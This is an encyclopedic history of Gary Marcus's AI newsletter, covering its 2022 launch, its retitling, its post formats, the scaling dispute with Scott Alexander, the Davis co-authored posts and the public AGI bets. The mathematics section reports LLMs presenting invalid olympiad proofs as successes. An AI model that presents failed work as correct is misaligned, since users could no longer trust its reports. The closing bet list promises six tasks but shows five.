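# The History of Gary Marcus's Newsletter, from The Road to AI We Can Trust to Marcus on AI

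## The launch in 2022 and the change of title

*Marcus on AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence that the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has written since May 2022. It appears on Substack, a platform for free and paid email newsletters. It was called *The Road to AI We Can Trust* for roughly its first two years, possibly a little longer. Marcus is one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, and the newsletter grew out of a quarrel he was having with it in the spring of 2022.

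Marcus came to the AI debate from psychology. His doctoral work at MIT, under Steven Pinker, was on why children say "goed" instead of "went", and he concluded that minds apply rules to symbols. Project Syndicate's *Gary Marcus* page lists him as emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning firm that Uber bought in 2016, and Robust.AI, which makes software for robots. Anja Kaspersen, interviewing him for Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), introduced him as the author of six books. The most relevant here is *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), which he wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university.

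The quarrel was about scaling, which means improving AI models by making them larger and using more data and computing power to train them. Scaling had worked strikingly well for large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the famous example in 2022. Marcus disagreed with researchers who thought that further scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable and as broad as human intelligence.

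### The "wall" essay

Marcus made his case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus on 10 March 2022. Deep learning is the technique behind LLMs, in which many-layered neural networks learn patterns from examples. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws", which described how language models improved as they grew. Marcus replied that Kaplan's team had measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that the laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He pointed to work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without becoming more truthful. He wanted a hybrid of deep learning and symbol manipulation, the rule-based approach of ordinary software. His strongest evidence was a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack,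 in which a purely symbolic program beat the top deep-learning entries by about three to one.

The title drew far more attention than the argument. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, a newsletter post of November 2023, Marcus recalled that thousands of people mocked him on Twitter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked him in April 2022. Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, had the company's new image generator, DALL-E 2, illustrate the title, and it garbled the words. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, joined in on Facebook on 7 May. In Fortune (2025) Marcus added Elon Musk to the list. These are the recollections of the person being mocked, but a tweet from the time supports the main points. *Gary Marcus*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a message of 9 April 2022 in which Marcus told Altman, Brockman, LeCun and the AI researcher Joscha Bach that each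 of them had ridiculed his title and missed his subject. He wrote that his subject was compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement.

Marcus has since reassessed the essay more than once. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (March 2024), he judged it "right on the money", though he would have softened the title slightly. In early 2025 he conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work. The journalist Garrison Lovely is more critical in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (2026), writing that headlines have announced a wall at least three times since 2022 while measured capabilities kept climbing steeply. The title has aged badly, but the narrower claim, that size alone would not be enough, is harder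 to judge because the companies did not rely on size alone. Lovely credits much of the later progress to models that reason step by step and learn from rewards for correct results.

### The first post

The newsletter began while the mockery continued. In mid-May 2022 Nando de Freitas, an executive at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, wrote on Twitter that AI was now "all about scale" and that "The Game is Over!" DeepMind had just unveiled Gato, a single model that could handle text, images and physical control tasks. Marcus wrote in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* that he had woken to the thread that morning.

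This is very probably the first post. Marcus recalled in 2023 that he conceived the newsletter on the day of the DeepMind declaration, and because of it. He wrote this essay on the morning he saw the thread, so there was almost no time for an earlier one.

"Alt Intelligence", a term he credited to the AI entrepreneur Naveen Rao, was his name for systems that use huge quantities of human data as a substitute for intelligence, without trying to work the way a mind does. He thought this a legitimate thing to study, since nobody yet knew how to build a flexible machine intelligence. His complaint was with the confidence. DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut on a horse and then fail to put a red cube on top of a blue one. Gato and Flamingo, another DeepMind model, made comparable blunders. Marcus held that errors of this family had been on record since 1988, when Pinker and the philosopher Jerry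 Fodor described them in separate articles, and that growth from millions of parameters to trillions had not removed them. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.)

De Freitas had closed by citing *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Marcus summarised its thesis as being that only more data and computation had ever moved AI forward, and called that half right. He answered that nearly all working software still depended on knowledge that people had put in by hand, and that a method's success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. He argued that AI should again take hints from human cognition, as its founders had.

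Marcus called the opposing view "Scaling-Über-Alles" but immediately admitted that the label was not entirely fair. De Freitas had asked for better memory, more efficient computation and new kinds of data, not just a larger model. Murray Shanahan of DeepMind sided with Marcus, and saw little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would reach human-level generality. In a postscript, Marcus asked people to subscribe if they wanted more "no-bullshit analysis of the current state of AI".

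Within weeks, Marcus published another post, *Horse rides astronaut*, about Imagen, an image generator that Google had announced and credited with a deep level of language understanding. He observed that it drew astronauts riding horses but failed when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders suggested that the model had learned common sense about who rides whom. A Google scientist then got the picture by rewording the request, which showed that the system could draw the scene. Marcus concluded that the fault lay in connecting the words to the image, which was part of the language understanding Google had claimed. He acknowledged that Google had not let him try the system, so he was working from other people's examples.

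### The exchange with Scott Alexander

That post helped start the newsletter's first large dispute. On 7 June 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published *My Bet* on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his widely read blog Slate Star Codex. *My Bet* described a cycle in which a company releases a model and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows it failing at trivial tasks and infers that the tasks need real intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

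Alexander tested this on Marcus's own lists. In January 2020 Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 had answered wrongly, saying, for instance, that two trophies plus one more made five. Alexander tried nine of them on a newer version of GPT-3 and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly they were marked. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from an August 2020 article by Marcus and Davis, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six. Alexander wrote that Marcus might still be right that these systems lacked something essential, but that none of the listed failures was evidence of it if the next model fixed them within a year or two.

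Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreeing that the models were more likely to answer any given question correctly but denying that anything had changed in kind. He argued that they had seen more text but still had no working picture of the world, so anyone who tried could make them fail again. He also complained, with some reason, that OpenAI had promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never followed up, so they had to use borrowed access to test it on about 150 examples. Davis made the best methodological point of the exchange, which was that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so his method could detect improvement but not backsliding. Marcus offered to bet that, given free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day.

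Alexander declined, because he expected them to. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he turned to the larger question of whether scaling was a dead end. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and reasoned noticeably better. His deliberately irresponsible guess for the human brain was a hundred trillion. He did not see how anyone could infer a dead end from that progression. He answered the charge that the models lacked a picture of the world by saying that people may build theirs out of ever deeper pattern-matching too. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and he argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old is missing a part of the brain. He called himself close to evenly divided on whether this theory was true, and ended with five forecasts, each with a probability.

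In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus first objected to how Alexander had portrayed him. He said that he had never claimed to have proof, only evidence, and that Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender, Judea Pearl and others had similar doubts. He also cited the paper on BIG-bench, a test of language models by 442 authors that had come out that week. Its conclusion called for "new approaches, rather than scale alone" on some abilities. Marcus put the chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with the 60% implied by Alexander's forecasts. He put the chance that it would need symbol manipulation at 80%, compared with the 34% he gave as Alexander's figure.

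Alexander had given 66% to AGI that both descends from deep learning and has no deliberately added symbolic machinery. The remaining 34% therefore also includes AGI that does not descend from deep learning, so it is not quite a like-for-like figure, and the gap between the two men over symbols was wider than Marcus made it.

Marcus accepted Alexander's two forecasts about paradigm shifts as bets. He also promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Alexander changed the word "proves" to satisfy Marcus, compared the two sets of odds and announced that he would stop. He noted that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. The bets went no further, and the two men had not settled a stake. Both forecasts can be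 judged only when most people agree that AGI exists.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…*, Pinker took up Alexander's question in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He allowed that each new GPT might "perhaps" avoid the blunders of the last, but insisted that extending a text is not what human language is for.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and a user of the forum LessWrong gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it answered every one correctly. Commenters objected that the prompts had been public for years and that OpenAI might have trained on them, though one who had reworded a couple found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another defended Marcus on the ground that he had identified whole classes of hard problems, of which the prompts were only samples. Someone replied that it should then be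 possible to build a test from those classes that models keep failing. This is the main problem for Marcus's side of the 2022 exchange, because he had said that the general weakness mattered and the particular prompts did not, yet those prompts were most of his evidence, and GPT-4 could answer them nine months later.

In a related, longer-running bet, Alexander wagered $100 in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor that by June 2025 an image model would get at least three of five intricate scenes right, including a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. According to his Astral Codex Ten post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when outside graders passed only one scene, and won at the deadline, when a model got all five right. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disputed the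 conclusion he drew from it. The same model had failed four times in a row to draw a stage that included a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and invited Alexander to bet on it.

### From one title to the other

The first title takes its wording from the subtitle of *Rebooting AI*. Marcus had used nearly the same phrase two months before the launch, when he wrote in the "wall" essay that "getting to AI we can really trust" would not be easy. The current title contains only his name and subject.

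Marcus changed the newsletter's title at some point between the middle of 2024 and the beginning of 2025. The best evidence is *AI Reading List*, a bibliography by the cognitive scientist Philip Rubin. It lists Marcus's posts under *The Road To AI We Can Trust* up to 30 May 2024 and under *Marcus on AI* from 20 January 2025, with no newsletter posts in between. These dates are only approximate, because Rubin typed the labels himself and could have kept using the old title after Marcus dropped it. For posts before late October 2023, Rubin gives only the web address, garymarcus.substack.com, which has stayed the same under both titles.

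In June 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed the newsletter as *Marcus on AI* but still had "the road to ai we can trust" in the entry's web address. Marcus appears to have published no explanation for the change. In March 2026 his About page had the new title, Substack's standard invitation to subscribe and an endorsement from the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, but did not mention the old title.

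## What the newsletter publishes and how often

Marcus has published about ten posts a month since the launch. Dave Goldblatt, who also writes a Substack newsletter, collected them in early 2026 to find out how often Marcus had been right. Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026) counts 474 posts from May 2022 to the start of March 2026. By June, Reletter counted 524. The difference would mean 50 posts in about three months, well above Marcus's usual rate, but the two counts may not cover the same things. Goldblatt wanted text he could extract claims from, while Reletter counts "issues", presumably everything that went out by email, so a bare link or a video clip might appear in one total and not the other.

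The newsletter's archive page is a better guide to the recent pace because it gives dates. It lists eleven posts for the 27 days from 14 October to 9 November 2026, or about twelve a month. Reletter describes the newsletter as daily, which is roughly right only for some weeks. In mid-2026, Marcus published five posts in about five days, then nothing for eight days.

It is harder to tell whether the pace rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The newsletter's *Sitemap* for 2023, an automatic index of that year's posts, has 70 titles but is incomplete. Rubin lists 48 newsletter posts from 2023, and 18 of those are missing from the sitemap, so Marcus published at least 88. If the sitemap is missing the same share of the posts Rubin did not list, the total is about 112. These totals work out to between seven and nine and a half posts a month, slightly below the long-run average.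 Neither list goes back to 2022, so a jump after ChatGPT's release remains possible, but the first full year after it was probably not the newsletter's busiest.

The dates show that Marcus writes in bursts, in response to the news. The two lists together have six posts for January 2023 and fifteen for February, when Microsoft and Google were demonstrating rival chatbots. They have four for May, June and July combined. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon reinstated him. The sitemap has twenty titles for the last six weeks of 2023, and the first eight are all about OpenAI.

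### The kinds of post

The long essay is the form closest to Marcus's magazine writing. A good example is *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, which he wrote in December 2022, within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. It opens with a humorous ChatGPT passage about losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence. Marcus then calls such systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". He argued that LLMs make frequent errors, cost almost nothing to run, and can be automated by anyone to produce misinformation in bulk. Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month in 2016, he wrote, while a custom-trained model now cost less than $500,000 to own outright.

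Marcus pointed to two recent cases. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. Marcus wanted similar bans on other platforms and stricter checks on who holds an account. He also suggested that the law might one day treat misinformation like libel if it was malicious and there was enough of it. Finally, he proposed combining LLMs with databases and the reasoning tools of older AI so that the models could check facts.

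The Stack Overflow case is good evidence for Marcus's claim about unreliability, since the site's moderators were already dealing with a flood of unreliable answers. It is weaker evidence for his claim about propaganda, which was still a forecast. The price comparison is also loose, because it compares the cost of one tool with the cost of running a whole operation.

Marcus writes his "breaking" notes much more quickly. On 5 November 2026 he published *Breaking: Mayhem in the market*, and suggested in the subtitle that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". The next day he published five predictions about what would follow. Some of these notes start from someone else's reporting. In mid-2026 he passed on a scoop by Madison Mills of Axios about three large stock-market flotations, and presented it as support for something he had written a few days earlier. In another note from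 the same fortnight he reported "further converging evidence" for an essay he had posted the day before. The notes therefore form something like a running argument, in which Marcus uses each news item to support a case he has already made. He occasionally uses the label as a joke, as in *Breaking news: AGI is not imminent!* (20 January 2025).

Marcus has published numbered lists since the newsletter's first month, starting with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (31 May 2022), a reply to the idea that AGI would arrive in 2029. He was still writing them on 15 October 2026, when he published *Generative AI in disarray*, with "seven brief items from Delhi". His shortest posts direct readers to his work elsewhere. On 3 September 2025, the newsletter's home page carried a pointer to his new essay in The New York Times, published that day.

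### Predictions and scorecards

Marcus also makes dated predictions and later grades them. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* begins with his seven predictions for the previous year, which he had summarised in a tweet of 10 March 2024. He had expected many models at about the level of GPT-4, a price war between their makers, little lasting advantage for any of them and no worthy GPT-5. He judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He also reviewed seven predictions about GPT-4 that he had made in December 2022, before its release. He found that they largely held for every model released in 2024, though one prediction was still pending.

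The same post sorted the new predictions by confidence. One of the predictions Marcus considered safest was that 2025 would not bring AGI. He was explicitly answering Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a later review on LessWrong, rated a very similar forecast by Musk "mostly false", but added that the uneven abilities of AI systems made the question hard to judge. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, which is a much better test because it has a number and a deadline.

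Other items are less useful. In the AGI prediction, he added that people would "continue to play games to weaken the definition", and it is hard to imagine a year in which he would have to mark that wrong. Marcus also grades his own predictions. Later in 2025, in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, he wrote that all 25 still seemed to be on track. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who, by Marcus's account, had been calling him "always wrong". The post ends by inviting serious investors to help him develop more reliable alternatives to LLMs, so his forecasting record was also part of a pitch.

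### How a post is put together

*Sam Altman's greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, a "breaking" post from 2026, shows how Marcus assembles his quicker pieces. He writes a sentence or two ending in a colon, then embeds someone else's post. One such line introduces a message from OpenAI's head of robotics, sent "just now". Marcus then recalls that Zoe Hitzig had resigned from the company a few weeks earlier over different issues, which he thought also reflected badly on Altman. Next he mentions growing anger on social media and a boycott, again with an embedded example. He ends by urging people to work elsewhere and use other companies' LLMs, and adds two hashtags, including #deleteChatGPT.

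The method is fast, and it lets readers see some of the material for themselves. But the embedded messages can only show that particular employees and users were unhappy. Marcus bases the title's claim about Altman's motives on his own view of Altman, which he had formed well before that week.

He used a similar method in 2024 in *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?*. Marcus quoted an article about OpenAI's governance that two former members of its board had published in The Economist that day, then added that governments could not be relied on either, because few have enough expertise and lobbying is extensive. The speed shows in the sentence about governments, which is missing a verb and reads "we can't governments here, either". He sometimes notes more serious corrections in the headline, as in *OpenAI's Waterloo? [with corrections]*.

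### Free posts and paying subscribers

According to Reletter, the newsletter publishes "only free issues" but has "thousands of paid subscribers". They are a small minority of the more than 123,000 subscribers, free and paid, that the home page advertises.

It is unclear what paying subscribers get for their money. Substack lets writers reserve comments, archives or extra posts for them, but Marcus does not advertise any such benefit. His About page has the platform's stock promise of "full access to the newsletter and website", which means little when the posts are already free. Most paying subscribers are probably paying to support the work rather than for access.

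### Posts that appear elsewhere

Free posts are also easy to reprint. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, reprinted several. Its blog ran the December 2022 essay on misinformation with a credit to *The Road to AI We Can Trust*. Communications of the ACM also carried *What Google Should Really Be Worried About* and *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, both newsletter posts from early 2023.

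Other outlets published reworked versions of newsletter posts. Scientific American ran a piece by Marcus arguing that systems like ChatGPT are entertaining but unreliable and could cause "an avalanche of misinformation". The December essay had made the same argument, calling the misinformation a tidal wave, and the magazine piece is very likely an adaptation. An earlier Scientific American article, on why AGI was less imminent than people thought, used the same example as the newsletter's first post, DeepMind's Gato.

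Material from the newsletter reached Fortune fastest. On 26 January 2025 Marcus told his readers that the race for "AI supremacy" was over, at least for now, and the next day Fortune ran his commentary on how China had redefined that race. On 28 January he posted a list of five things that most people did not understand about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had prompted the two earlier pieces. Fortune published the list three days later, expanded to eight items.

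Fortune has also used the newsletter as a news source. In *Longtime AI critic Gary Marcus sees a 'Shakespearean tragedy'* (April 2024), Paolo Confino reported on a newsletter post in which Marcus reacted to revelations about how widely AI companies had scraped copyrighted data.

### Goldblatt's scoring of the claims

Marcus's own scorecards cover a few dozen predictions. Goldblatt set out to score everything testable in the newsletter, using two AI models. Anthropic's Claude extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts and recorded a date, a target and a type, such as descriptive or causal, for each. It then judged each claim on the evidence as of 2 March 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT separately checked 164 broader themes against documents published by AI companies. Goldblatt treated ChatGPT's results as a conservative cross-check on Claude's, then reconciled the two.

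Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and at his best when he was specific and technical. He gave some of the figures in a Hacker News discussion copied by Frontpage. Claude found 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to state falsehoods as fact, supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble in AI contradicted. Goldblatt said that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus made them increasingly often even as contradictory evidence accumulated. The two models agreed on the claims about the bubble and security flaws but disagreed on less clear-cut cases.

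The programmers in the discussion quickly found the weak point, which is that no human had checked the verdicts. A commenter called dvt found a claim in the data that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Claude had marked it "supported" without giving a source. Goldblatt replied that good evidence for the claim exists, including investigations by the US road-safety regulator, but admitted that the dataset contains none of it and that the verdict amounted to "Claude said so". He called the project closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict". He also had no good answer to the objection that using LLMs to judge claims about LLMs is circular.

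The scoring has problems that better sourcing would not fix. Another commenter, cortesi, pointed out that many of the supported claims were trivial or matters of opinion, such as the observation that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Such claims raise the overall score but don't show whether Marcus is reliable on the large questions. Probably the most important objection came from logicprog, a user who said he used to be a fan. He thought that most of Marcus's specific criticisms were correct and that even AI enthusiasts accepted them, but that Marcus largely ignored the progress made in fixing those faults. A claim-by-claim score cannot detect that omission because it covers only the claims Marcus makes. Someone else noted that because each claim is scored separately, a true remark about a chatbot's mistake earns full credit even when Marcus uses it to support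 a wrong conclusion about the industry.

The bubble figure also has a timing problem. An undated prediction that a bubble will burst is not refuted because the bubble is still there in March 2026. Marcus announced eight months later that it might have popped. A bad day on the markets does not prove him right, but it shows how much those 63 verdicts depend on the day Claude gave them. The claims about hallucination are less affected, since many of them describe how a particular system behaved at the time.

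Marcus does not appear to have replied to the study. One participant argued that he would be unwise to welcome even the favourable verdicts, because that would mean trusting LLMs to judge evidence, which he has spent years telling people they can't do.

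## Ernest Davis and other co-authors

Marcus writes nearly all of the newsletter alone. When he shares a byline, it is usually with Ernest Davis, his co-author on *Rebooting AI*. Davis studies common-sense reasoning, the use of everyday knowledge to infer, for instance, that water will run out of an overturned glass.

Marcus and Davis had been writing together for nine years when the newsletter began. Davis's *Writings for a general audience* lists joint articles going back to April 2013, when the Financial Times ran one on mathematics as the language of science. During the 2022 exchange with Scott Alexander, Marcus called Davis his "partner in crime" and said that much of what Alexander attributed to him was their joint work.

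Davis lists eleven pieces written with Marcus since the launch. He files the first three under the Communications of the ACM blog: one on Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy (November 2022), one on ChatGPT's blunders (January 2023), and one on how not to test GPT-3 (February 2023). Rubin gives newsletter addresses for the last two, so they appeared in both places. In three posts in October 2023, the pair disputed reports that AGI had arrived, described hallucinations in models that handle images, and explained why it is hard to get GPT to work with external tools. Davis lists nothing with Marcus for 2024. Five posts followed between January and July 2025, on common sense, DeepMind's geometry program AlphaGeometry2, LLMs and mathematical proof, a graph of AI scaling, and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

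The July 2025 post may be the last that Davis and Marcus wrote together. It was still the newest joint item on Davis's list in February 2026, and Marcus alone signed every post on the archive page for mid-October to early November 2026. Davis's name comes first on three of the eleven joint posts, and all three are about mathematics, so he probably led those.

### How to test a language model

*How Not to Test GPT-3* was a reply to Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford. Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023) reported giving several models the tests that psychologists use to find out whether a child has a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think. Dave Gilson describes a typical test in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (2023), an article for Stanford's business school. A child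 sees that a sweet box contains pencils and has to say what somebody else would expect to find in it. Kosinski wrote 20 variations, and the GPT-3.5 model of November 2022 got 85% of them right.

Marcus and Davis objected that GPT had been trained on articles about these tests and "may have memorized" the answers. An LLM's correct answer may therefore be less informative than that of a four-year-old, who has not read the psychology literature. Kosinski replied that he had written his versions so that the models would not have seen them. This addresses word-for-word copying, but a model could still have learned the puzzle's usual structure and answer.

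The post's own counter-examples were less solid. In one, somebody moves a bookmark while its owner is out of the room, and ChatGPT misjudged where she would think it was. A reader pointed out that she might see the bookmark when she came back, reworded the question to rule that out, and got the right answer. Another reader complained that the tests were hard to repeat because the post did not give the "temperature", the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Marcus and Davis had been more careful with their GPT-3 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which gave every result along with the settings.

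Kosinski's later work supported the complaint more than the bookmark did. For a revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he built 40 tasks. Each had a story in which a character holds a false belief, three closely matched stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. The November 2022 model solved only 20% of the tasks, so Marcus and Davis were right that the original test was too easy to pass. But GPT-4 solved 75% under the same rules, so better testing did not show that the ability was beyond LLMs.

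### The mathematics posts

Davis and Marcus had stronger evidence for *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, which they published on 5 April 2025. They relied on *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of how LLMs handled that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's best high-school students. Contestants have to write full proofs, so a lucky guess at the answer is not enough. One problem asks for every positive integer k such that, for all positive n, the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0) to C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1.

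The researchers gave the problems to leading models within hours of the contest, so the answers were almost certainly not in the training data. Experts marked the proofs. Davis and Marcus named six models that all scored 5% or less, including OpenAI's o1-pro, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in "thinking" mode.

Davis and Marcus did not think the low scores were shameful, since many professional mathematicians have to work hard at these problems. They worried that the models had presented every failed proof as a success, whereas human contestants usually know when they are stuck. They contrasted the models with DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which write proofs in a symbolic form that another program can check, so they may fail to find a proof but can't present a wrong one as correct.

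They also answered two critics. Lucas Nestler, an AI researcher, had accused the study's researchers of faking their results, and posted a proof by OpenAI's o3 to show that the model could do better. Davis and Marcus found that this proof was invalid too and explained the error at the end of the post. Marcus's quick solo notes rarely include this kind of checking. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, suggested more reasonably that better prompts would have raised the scores. Davis and Marcus agreed that prompts can help but wanted evidence that they would here, and added that olympiad contestants don't need to be told to think hard.

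The scores were soon out of date. By the end of April, a revised version of *Proof or Bluff?* included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got about 25%. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Davis and Marcus called the two companies' results "awfully impressive". Davis was well placed to judge, having come sixth in the USA Olympiad as a high-school student. Each company's system solved the first five problems perfectly and scored nothing on the sixth. By the post's count, 26 teenagers did better and 45 had the same score, so Davis and Marcus thought it "preposterous" for OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck to suggest that this might be AI's moon landing.

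The most useful part of the post compares the two sets of answers. On a geometry problem, DeepMind's system gave the kind of classical proof the examiners probably had in mind. OpenAI's system turned the whole problem into algebra and needed more than 300 lines. Its answers also read like someone muttering reassurances while working, a style so unlike that of other LLMs that Davis and Marcus doubted the system was a standard LLM. DeepMind ran its test under the organisers' supervision and let them grade the answers, while OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges. Neither company explained how its system worked.

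Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. The research group used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, and found that the 2025 exam was unusually lopsided, with five easy or medium problems and one that Chen rated "brutal". Solving only the first five therefore revealed little about how the systems would handle ordinary hard problems.

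The post's forecasting was worse. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Davis and Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". They wrote that the only theorem of even middling importance AI had proved on its own was the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Schmidt's prediction may have been some months early, but it was much more accurate than theirs.

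Davis and Marcus's worry about false proofs has held up better. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The remedy has largely been computer-checked proof, which Davis and Marcus admired in AlphaProof. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer could verify.

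### Sasha Luccioni

Sasha Luccioni is the only newsletter co-author besides Davis on Rubin's reading list, which is selective. On 17 April 2023 she and Marcus published *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, which warned against attributing beliefs, feelings or plans to chatbots. Luccioni was then a researcher and climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post was partly a response to US senator Chris Murphy, who had tweeted about AI as if it had decided to teach itself things.

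Luccioni and Marcus used the psychologists' term "overattribution", and compared chatbots to Furbies, toys that seemed to their owners to be learning to talk, although the makers had programmed every stage in advance. Their best evidence was that a chatbot said in one reply that it understood language and in another that it did not, which suggests that asking a chatbot whether it understands is a poor way to find out. They argued that overattribution makes people easier to defraud and readier to accept bad medical or financial advice. They also mentioned a man who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, but cautioned that the cause was hard to establish. They wanted public education, watermarks on machine-made text and limits on where companies may use such models.

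Marcus has not always followed this advice. In their April 2025 post, he and Davis complain of the models' "refusal" to admit ignorance and their "obstinate preference" for plausible wrong answers.

Marcus has other co-authors outside the newsletter. In May 2026, for example, Fortune published an article he wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques about the lack of a good test for some 1,200 AI bills in the United States.

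### The public bets

Marcus's bets are also joint work, because two people have to agree on what would prove one of them wrong. The earliest was a challenge to Elon Musk, who had said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 in the open letter of 31 May 2022. He signed the letter alone, but had adapted the terms from something he and Davis had just written at the request of a person working with Metaculus, a forecasting site.

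The letter listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives
- answer similar questions about a novel, going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

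Musk would win if AI managed three of them. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three.

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake. On 3 June 2022, he and Marcus wrote in Fortune that other experts had since raised the pool to half a million dollars, in an article titled *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. Musk had not replied a week after the letter. Marcus offered Musk another bet in April 2024, after Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had offered to raise that bet to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted either bet.

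Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, did accept a bet. He and Marcus announced it on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The bet covers ten tasks, at odds of 10 to 1. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose where the loser's money goes. At these odds Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. He and Marcus attribute the odds to Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

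Marcus and Brundage took their criteria from two earlier newsletter essays, of 2023 and 2024, but four of the ten tasks go back to the letter to Musk: the film, the novel, the code and the proofs. They dropped the cooking because they wanted to leave out robotics. The other six tasks are to:

- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
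- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write Pulitzer-standard books with little or no human help
- write Oscar-standard screenplays, also with little or no help
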